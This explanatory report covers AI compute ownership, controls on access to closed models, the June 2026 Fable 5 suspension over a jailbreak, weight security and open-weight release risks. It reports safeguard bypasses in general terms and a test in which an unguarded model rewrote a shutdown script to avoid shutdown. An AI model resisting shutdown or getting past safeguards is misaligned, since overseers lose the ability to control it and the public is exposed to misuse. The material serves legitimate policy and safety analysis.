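| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033, owed even if Anthropic uses less |

Anthropic's compute commitments total $900.9 billion, including leases and some obligations that run to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Only $70.7 billion of that is due in the year starting October 2026.

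Several suppliers also finance their tenants. Microsoft and SoftBank, the parent of SB Energy, are large shareholders in OpenAI. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more on certain conditions. Amazon bought $5 billion in April, when Anthropic also agreed to buy up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from it, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more in $5 billion portions, each tied to a compute capacity milestone. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists commitments of up to $10 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and up to $5 billion from Microsoft, made in November 2025 alongside Anthropic's first large order for Microsoft's cloud.

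These investments give the cloud companies only limited formal power over Anthropic. The shares Google and Amazon bought this year carry no votes, and Anthropic's agreements cap Google's stake at 14.99 per cent and Amazon's at 12 per cent, though either investor can waive its own cap. The cloud companies have more leverage as Anthropic's suppliers. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" when capacity is short, and could learn enough about its operations to compete with it better. Anthropic also sells through them, and cloud marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

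Anthropic has tried to reduce this dependence by writing software that lets it move work among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. It has also begun a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners set up and manage datacentres for it. It will lease the equipment for $125.2 billion over five years, so it will gain more control over its sites but still won't own most of the chips.

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is the most precarious. Under the terms in SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quoted in May, the rent was $1.25 billion a month and either party could leave on 90 days' notice. Under later agreements, the rent rises to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects this month. After fixed periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can again cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX, which develops competing models, could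 then take back a large part of Anthropic's compute within a few months, though it would lose more than $37 billion a year in rent.

Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other company, and also rents chips from SpaceX. Since October it has had a contract for 110,000 GPUs at $920 million a month. If these are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, they are equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, at roughly $4.50 an hour for each. Long contracts a year earlier cost between $1.30 and $1.60 an hour.

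### What open-weight developers have

Epoch AI's estimates of compute use cover only American developers so far. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) attributes this to the researchers' greater familiarity with the American industry. There are no comparable figures for DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba, but the total compute owned by Chinese companies sets a rough limit. Together they owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and Anthropic alone probably used more than that. Even with the highest estimate for smuggling, Chinese companies would have had about 2.6 million to share among all their AI developers, cloud services and recommendation systems.

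Individual companies have disclosed much smaller numbers, though these describe particular jobs rather than whole fleets. DeepSeek used just over 2,000 H800s to train V3 and about as many to serve its models in February 2025. OpenAI had around 386,000 H100-equivalents in December 2024. Moonshot ran short of chips after it launched Kimi K3.

Chinese developers can rent additional computing capacity abroad. ByteDance, for example, is a customer of Oracle's cloud. Within China, Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the main source of new computing capacity, at least on paper, after tighter export controls interrupted Nvidia's official sales.

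The open-weight developers with the most compute are American companies that keep their best models closed. Meta's lab had about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Google, Amazon and OpenAI have also released open-weight models. Their total capacity is a poor guide to how much compute they put into those releases. Reflection AI, an American start-up that specialises in open-weight models, is a better example of what an independent developer can afford. It rents compute from SpaceX for $150 million a month. At the price Google pays, that would rent about 46,000 H100-equivalents, less than 3 per cent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

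But Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind the best closed model, so a developer's chip count is a poor predictor of how far behind its best model is.

### The narrower points upstream

Chip design is far more concentrated than chip ownership. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025 in H100-equivalents. Nvidia supplied 2.96 million, or 65.5 per cent, followed by Google with 976,000, AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and Huawei with 132,000. The same concentration index is about 4,800 for these five, almost four times the figure for owners.

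Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon all depend on one manufacturer, the Taiwanese company TSMC. By industry estimates, TSMC took about 70 per cent of the world's revenue from contract chipmaking in 2025, and its share of advanced AI chips is higher. It prints the chips' finest features with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and SK Hynix had more than half of that market in 2025.

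These suppliers limit how many chips anyone can own. In 2025 the scarcest inputs were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. TSMC also does much of that packaging. Europe 2031 expects EUV machines to become the main constraint later. It assumes the world will have about 700 of them by 2031 and forecasts that growth in AI compute, measured by power, will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold.

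## How access to closed models is controlled

Every request to a closed model goes through the developer or one of its hosts, so the developer can check, refuse, or record it, or stop accepting requests altogether. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, described this as an emerging way to deploy AI safely. Under structured access, people use a model without receiving a copy. The aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading while letting people use the safe ones. The developer must therefore limit what users can do with the model and stop them from removing those limits by modifying or reverse engineering it. Shevlane argued that cloud services do both better than software on a user's own machine.

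### From the account to the answer

Users need an account to send requests to a closed model. Developers typically ask individuals for an email address, a phone number and a payment card. They give business customers an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer with each request. Accounts and keys let developers bill and ban customers, but they don't show who is using the model, because a business may use one key for a product with a million users, and people can steal, share or resell accounts.

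Developers also restrict access by country. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China or Russia, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies more than half owned by businesses from countries it does not serve. A host can estimate a user's location from their internet address, phone number and billing details. These checks turn away casual users, but determined ones can disguise their address or buy access through a reseller. The checks also don't reveal nationality, so a host can't distinguish a French engineer in Boston from an American one.

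Usage terms forbid activities such as writing malware or training a competing model. They give the developer grounds to close an account or sue, but they can't block a request. These penalties matter much more to a company, which has a reputation and assets to lose, than to a criminal using a stolen payment card.

The next check is on the request itself. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and also use classifiers, separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. The classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts. When one of them flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

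OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-5.6 check an answer as the model writes it. In higher-risk cases, the system can pause, have a larger model review the conversation, and withhold the answer, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

Classifiers have trouble with requests that could serve either attack or defence. A request to find the flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from a thief. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Because of this "safety margin", someone who gets slightly past a classifier usually gets only something harmless. But the margin also interrupts ordinary users. Suppose one session in 10,000 is an attempt at serious misuse, and the classifiers interrupt one in 20. Even if they catch every attacker, only one interrupted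 session in 500 involves an attacker.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviours rather than a specific one. Before Fable 5's launch, outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break its classifiers and found no universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. OpenAI used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip to search GPT-5.6's safeguards for weaknesses, mainly universal jailbreaks. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that they can be detected before anyone uses them at scale.

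Logging helps companies detect attacks spread over many requests that each seem innocent. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds, and its staff can then search it for such attacks. OpenAI likewise reviews flagged accounts across several conversations, which helps it tell a persistent attacker from a security researcher. Logging cannot stop the first harmful answer, and customers give up some privacy. An attack lasting several months would also outlast most of Anthropic's records.

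Rate limits cap how much each account can use. They slow automated probing and the bulk collection of answers, although someone with many accounts can get around them. Companies often set them mainly to ration chips. In July, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its more expensive subscriptions at half the normal usage limits. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed Anthropic's earlier plan to leave the model out of subscriptions to concerns about computing capacity.

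If these checks fail, the developer can close the user's account or withdraw the model from everyone. But someone who has already obtained working attack code keeps it, and a banned user may come back under another name.

A host can make a model less useful for some purposes without cutting anyone off, and users have little way of checking what it does with their requests. The day after Fable 5's launch, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had withdrawn hidden limits on the model after researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage".

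### Fewer restrictions for vetted users

Strict safeguards hinder the security staff who most need a model that can find software flaws, so developers have offered less restricted versions to vetted users. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through Project Glasswing. In June it released one new model under two names. The public got Fable 5, which had the full set of classifiers, while Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity classifiers.

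OpenAI made a similar shift in April, from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. By May it had three levels of access, which *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes.

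| Version | Who could use it at launch | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | The public | Classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Project Glasswing partners | No blocking of cybersecurity work |
| GPT-5.5 | The public | Standard |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Vetted defenders | Fewer refusals for defensive work |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | Fewest refusals, with stricter identity checks and monitoring |

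OpenAI illustrated the levels with a software flaw that was already public. The standard GPT-5.5 declined to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw and offered safer help, such as a tool to detect vulnerable versions. The Trusted Access version wrote the code but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking live targets and tried it on a vulnerable test system. OpenAI had trained that version mainly to refuse less, and didn't expect it to be much more capable.

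Access tiers can also vary by subject. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to let selected life scientists use the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards.

Tiered access depends on vetting users well and keeping others out of their accounts. Since 1 June, OpenAI has required individuals using its most permissive cyber models to turn on login protection that resists phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up their credentials. This does little to stop a vetted employee from deliberately misusing the model. Tiers also exclude legitimate users whom the developer has not yet approved.

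Both companies still work this way. Anthropic sells its latest public model, Fable 5.2, directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI announced a new restricted model on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. The model is trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. OpenAI released it first to a small number of approved customers because of concerns that it could greatly aid cyberattacks, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

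### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The findings reached the government through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

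At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Even a passport check at login would have left a large gap because, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains, customers also reach models through internal tools, autonomous agents and other companies' products. For example, a foreign employee at a Chicago law firm might use software that sends requests to Fable 5 without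 the employee knowing.

The public learned the government's case largely from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. In Sacks's account, as summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that he linked to the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. Some reports connected the order to fears that a China-linked group might use the jailbreak to reach Mythos's abilities, but those reports relied on anonymous sources, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes.

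In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It argued that if recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak became the general rule, every frontier developer would have to stop releasing new models. It did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

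The company later tested whether other models could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot's family of open-weight models, could write the same exploit code. If those tests are right, the suspension did little to hinder an attacker who already knew about the alternatives.

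Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it had outside support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, said almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the order (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*). The government may have had evidence it did not publish, but the case for an immediate worldwide ban looks weak based on what is public.

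Some critics suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over the company's refusal to allow certain military uses of its models, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company should expect a government to believe it when it keeps describing its product as a munition.

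The government eased the order on 26 June. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5, according to Bove (2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also interrupted more harmless coding work. The company promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. It also offered officials earlier access to new models, and computing power to test them.

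Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting a common scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the technique that led to the suspension would score low on the first criterion.

The settlement left Commerce with the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Commerce set no criteria for doing so and offered no right of appeal.

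### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it immediately needs a licence for certain exports. It had often sent such letters to stop chip sales to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered all foreigners, wherever they were.

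American export rules also apply inside the United States, where releasing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The legal dispute is about what Anthropic releases when its model answers a prompt.

Model weights are the clearest case, because giving a foreign employee access to them is probably a release of technology. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a rule about weights would apply only to some of Anthropic's staff, possibly including people needed to fix the problem. The government had also abandoned a Biden-era rule that would have added model weights to the list of controlled items.

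A model's answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop something the rules already cover, such as hacking tools. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, notes that Commerce targeted the models themselves and did not name any such answers or tools.

In practice, the order restricted access to the running model, and this is where the government's position is weakest. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and has held that the mere potential to access technology does not release it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not clearly cover it.

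The government could reply that access amounts to release because users might recover a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

The regulation Commerce cited also fits the order poorly. It concerns military-intelligence uses in a set of countries including China and Russia, but the order applied equally to civilians from other countries, such as a British accountant. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked what evidence there was of military-intelligence use and whether Commerce had followed the consultation process required for controls on emerging technology.

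Legion LegalTech, an American company that used the models, sued on 23 June. It described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later.

### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was offline, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 because they wanted time to build a system for testing new models. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

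OpenAI agreed, and opened a preview on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that about 20 partners would get access at first and that the government approved each one. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but said the arrangement should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. After the Anthropic order, though, developers had good reason to take a government request seriously. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Critics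 also warned that without published criteria, officials could favour some companies over others.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

The two cases show that customers who build on a closed model can lose access in an evening because of a letter to someone else, even if they have a contract and a good record with the developer. Spencer Fane advises companies to plan for this in their contracts and have a substitute ready. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. Cloud companies can also interrupt a service that runs on their chips,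 but usually with more warning. Commerce gave less than 90 minutes' notice, while SpaceX would have to give 90 days' notice even under its unusually loose contract with Anthropic.

### Keeping the weights from thieves

All these controls depend on keeping the weights in the hands of the developer and its hosts. A thief with a copy and enough chips could run the model without an account, classifiers or logs, and the developer could not switch it off. The copy would keep its trained refusals, but the thief could weaken them with further training.

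Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model and differ largely in their classifiers, which are separate from the weights. Anyone who stole the weights from a datacentre serving the public version would therefore get the capabilities that Anthropic reserves for its Glasswing partners.

Attackers can break in from outside, recruit or deceive an employee, or tamper with software that the developer relies on. Models can also leak through customers and hosts. In January 2024, a version of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Each additional host adds machines and people to protect. For example, Google manages one version of the Claude service on Google Cloud, and Anthropic manages another.

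Developers encrypt stored weights, limit how many staff can access them, and require more than one person to approve sensitive actions. Encrypting stored weights does not protect them while the model is running, because chips need them in usable form. Some newer chips can keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside a protected area of the processor, so even the datacentre's operator cannot easily read it.

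Developers can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. This works because weights are large and answers are small. DeepSeek's weights are public, but its figures make a useful example. Each of its servers generated about 14,800 tokens per second, or roughly 59 kilobytes of text. The weights of DeepSeek-V3 take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. If a server could send out data no faster than its normal output, copying them would take:

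671 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ 59,000 bytes per second ≈ 11.4 million seconds, or about 130 days

The limit gives the security team time to notice a theft. But DeepSeek's whole service generated 168 billion tokens a day, about 670 gigabytes of text, so a thief who controlled every server could hide that much stolen data in one day's traffic. The limit helps most against someone who has broken into a few machines, and much less against an insider who can change it.

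## What changes when a model's weights are released

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get a copy that they would otherwise have to steal. The developer can still run a hosted service with accounts, filters and logs, as DeepSeek does, but those apply only to people who use that service.

### Controls that end with release

| Control | On the developer's own service | On a downloaded copy |
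|---|---|---|
| Accounts and identity checks | The developer decides who gets in | None, unless whoever runs the copy adds them |
| Classifiers and filters | Check every request and answer | Not part of the weights |
| Logs | The developer can search them for misuse | Stay with whoever runs the copy, if they keep any |
| Trained-in refusals | Active | Active at first, but removable |
| Fixing a weakness | One change reaches every user | Reaches only those who download the new version |
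| Withdrawal | Possible within minutes | Impossible |

When people use an open-weight model through a host, the host applies the controls instead of the developer. But hosts' standards differ, and someone planning an attack can choose the least strict host or run a private copy.

Once a model's weights are released, its developer can no longer force users to update it. This gets less attention than the inability to withdraw the model, but it matters just as much. When Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique behind the June suspension, every Fable 5 user got it as soon as the service returned. If Moonshot found a similar weakness in Kimi K3, it could publish a corrected version, but an attacker would keep using the old one. In a July 2026 post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic said that open-weight models potentially carry more risk than closed ones because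 guardrails are very hard to apply to them, their use is hard to monitor, and nobody can withdraw them.

A model's refusals are released with its weights, but people who have the weights can remove them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face holds thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open-weight models, and that hundreds of such versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared after its release in August 2025. They say that removing the refusals takes little expertise or money. Only one person needs to do it, because others can download the result. Özcan and colleagues noted in their earlier policy report that users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident while training it further for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change.

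Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gives some idea of how much the hosted safeguards contribute. It compares the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with and without additional guardrails. DeepSeek paid for the work but could not revise or veto the findings. When attackers adapted their prompts to get round the refusals, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The guardrails improved its resistance to attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain on biological risks.

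In another test, the unguarded model rewrote a shutdown script to avoid being switched off in 40 per cent of relevant cases, compared with 12 per cent with guardrails. Concordia AI advises caution about this result because the model often identified the scenario as this kind of test. The evaluators worked through an API and got past the model's refusals with prompts alone. Someone who could retrain the weights would presumably get further.

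### What still limits a released model

Before release, the developer can decide whether and when to publish the weights. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 only as a hosted service from 16 July 2026 and published the weights later that month. It did the same with K3.1 Pro in the autumn. A hosted period gives a developer time to see how people misuse a model and to fix problems while it still can. But Moonshot's hosted periods lasted less than two weeks, and it had promised the weights in advance, so changing its mind would have been awkward.

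Withholding a model's weights is by far the strongest control over that model, but it does little to limit what becomes available to the world, because each developer decides for itself what to release. If one company considers a model too dangerous to publish, another may release a comparable one a few months later.

Özcan and colleagues suggest a compromise for high-stakes uses, in which some weights would be available only to verified users. Such limits may be hard to enforce, since LLaMA's weights leaked quickly even though Meta had meant them only for approved researchers.

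Licences bind companies much better than they bind criminals. For example, the licence for Kimi K2 asked only that very large commercial products display the name "Kimi K2". The licence for its successor, Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro is built, goes further by requiring a separate agreement with large companies that sell access to models. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) quotes the clause, which counts the revenue of affiliated companies towards the $20 million threshold, so a large group cannot avoid it by using a small subsidiary.

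The blog Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The clause therefore gives Moonshot influence over which large companies sell K3. These companies have assets and customers to lose, and Moonshot can easily see what they sell. The clause does nothing to stop a fraudster with a private copy, who has no reason to read the licence and whom Moonshot would struggle to find.

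Platforms such as Hugging Face can delete files, and hosts can refuse customers. Deletion makes a model harder to find, especially one as large as K3, which few people will store just in case. But it does not remove copies people have already downloaded, and the thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face suggest that the platform has seldom deleted such models. Platforms can probably deter casual users but not determined ones.

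The largest models are too big to run on home computers, but a criminal group with some money could rent the hardware, since anyone who passes a rental company's checks can run K3 for $64 an hour. Hardware also becomes less of an obstacle over time as smaller models catch up to the abilities of larger ones.

### What users gain

A company that runs its own copy of a model doesn't need anyone's permission to keep using it. Fable 5's customers lost their service in an evening in June 2026, while users of Kimi K2.7 or GLM-5.2 kept theirs. A private copy also stays the same. Anthropic put hidden limits on Fable 5 and then withdrew them, but it could not have added them to weights that customers already held.

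Users can also keep confidential data on their own machines. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers open models important for analysing sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing. But most users of the largest models rent access from a host, which then receives their data.

Some uses are too small or too remote for a hosted service. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. It also describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence meant to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them. People who have a model's weights can adapt it to needs like these without waiting for its developer to take an interest.

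Nobody seems to have measured the total benefit of releasing weights well. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of open-weight models and inferred the effect from research on open-source software. Amodei worries about the release of the most capable models, but calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

When a model's weights are released, researchers can record the intermediate results of its calculations, change parts of it and observe the effects. Through an ordinary API, they see only its answers and perhaps some probabilities. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a project that required access to the weights. The researchers added new experts to a trained model, moved hazardous knowledge into them and then deleted those experts.

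Research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, also relies on access to weights. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies which found that training on a few examples can quickly restore knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove. If only developers could run such experiments, outsiders would have to rely on developers' claims about how well these methods work.

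Weights are less useful for studying how a model came to know something, since most developers withhold the training data. Researchers usually have to train models from scratch to test the effect of changing that data. Stella Biderman, of the non-profit research group EleutherAI, told Fortune (2025) that this is rare in public research because it is slow and expensive.

### How much risk does a release add?

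Almost any useful model can help somebody do harm, so the fact that a model could be misused says little about whether its developer should publish it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools:

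marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment of an open model's marginal risk into six steps. The assessor names a specific threat, works out how serious it already is without open models, and asks what defences exist. The assessor then gathers evidence of what the open model adds, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. For example, a model that can explain how to write a phishing email may add little risk, because criminals already write convincing ones and spam filters work whoever wrote the message. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to published research on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found that the research was too incomplete to establish the marginal risk.

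OpenAI used similar reasoning for gpt-oss. Its staff trained the model to perform malicious tasks, to see what an attacker could make it do, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues object that existing models are "a moving target" and that nobody outside OpenAI supervised the decision. OpenAI did more than DeepSeek and Alibaba, which released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

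How much an open-weight model adds to what people can already do depends heavily on which ability one tests. In mid-2026 a cybersecurity firm reportedly found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, equalled Anthropic's Mythos. Fortune (2026) noted that GLM-5.2 seemed to spot many of the same software flaws, as several other public models could. GLM-5.2 therefore added little on that task. Mythos stood out because it could combine flaws into working attacks and carry them out by itself. An open-weight model that could do this would add a great deal, because Anthropic gives Mythos only to vetted users.

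The fair baseline for judging an open-weight model is what an attacker can actually get from a closed model, rather than the closed model's score on a test. An open-weight model that only equals a closed one on a test of hacking can still add to what criminals can do, because the closed model has classifiers around it and staff who can read its logs, and a criminal using the open one faces neither. For weak models the two baselines were nearly the same. The gap between them grows as closed models become more capable and their developers guard them more strictly.

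Tests at the time of release can also underestimate what people will later do with the weights. Moonshot turned Kimi K3 into the much stronger K3.1 Pro mainly by adding post-training. Other organisations can try the same with any model whose weights are published. They may have years to do it, and better methods than existed when the developer tested the model.

Small additions also accumulate. If each release raised the expected harm by 5 per cent, every developer could say that its own contribution was minor, but after ten releases the expected harm would be 63 per cent higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). An assessor using the framework can detect this increase by measuring from a fixed starting point, but a developer that compares its model only with the latest rival will miss it.

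People disagree most about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. An industry letter in July 2026 argued that it does. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and gives biology as the example. A capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a virus with easily obtained materials, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. The letter's view is more plausible in cybersecurity, because a program's owner can use the same model to find and fix its flaws, though the fix must reach users before the attack does. Amodei wants testing before release to settle the matter. Tests can show what a model can do, but they are worse at predicting how quickly hospitals or software companies will react.

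Marginal risk is still the right test, and models well behind the frontier will usually pass it. The test is much less reassuring for a frontier model, because no comparable tool is freely available and nobody can undo the release if it proves to be a mistake.

### Protections meant to survive release

If users can remove a model's refusals, its developer can try to keep it from learning dangerous information in the first place. The simplest way is to filter the training data. OpenAI says it did this for gpt-oss, particularly for hazardous biological knowledge. Filtering resists later tampering better than unlearning, because an attacker has to teach the model the subject instead of recovering knowledge that unlearning left in the model.

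Filtering has several limits. Someone has to identify the dangerous text among trillions of tokens, and that text may also teach the model useful things. For example, a model that learned nothing about how software fails probably couldn't write excellent software. Users can also give a filtered model the missing information by supplying documents or letting it search the web. Finally, filtering produces one model with one set of abilities, so a developer that also wants an unfiltered version for vetted scientists must train twice.

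Researchers at AE Studio, working with Anthropic, tried to solve the last problem with a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). They add small modules to each layer, one for each sensitive subject. On general text, the training program updates the shared weights. On text about virology, it always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the virology module, which the developer can delete before publishing the weights. The developer could keep the complete model on its own servers for approved users. With four modules, each of which can be kept or deleted, one training run gives 16 versions.

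Roland and colleagues measured the results with a "compute ratio". A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did after 60 per cent of its training. The ratio for a deleted subject never gets close to zero, because general knowledge of language helps with any text. In a small test on children's stories, the ratio for one deleted topic was 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering, while topics the researchers kept averaged about 0.95 with either method.

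The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp as a stand-in for specialised code. GRAM removed each subject about as well as filtering. When half the training data had no labels, GRAM did much better than filtering, with a ratio of 0.60 on deleted subjects compared with 0.85. Once a module has begun to specialise, it seems to absorb much of the unlabelled text on its subject. This is probably GRAM's most useful property, since no developer can label all its data correctly.

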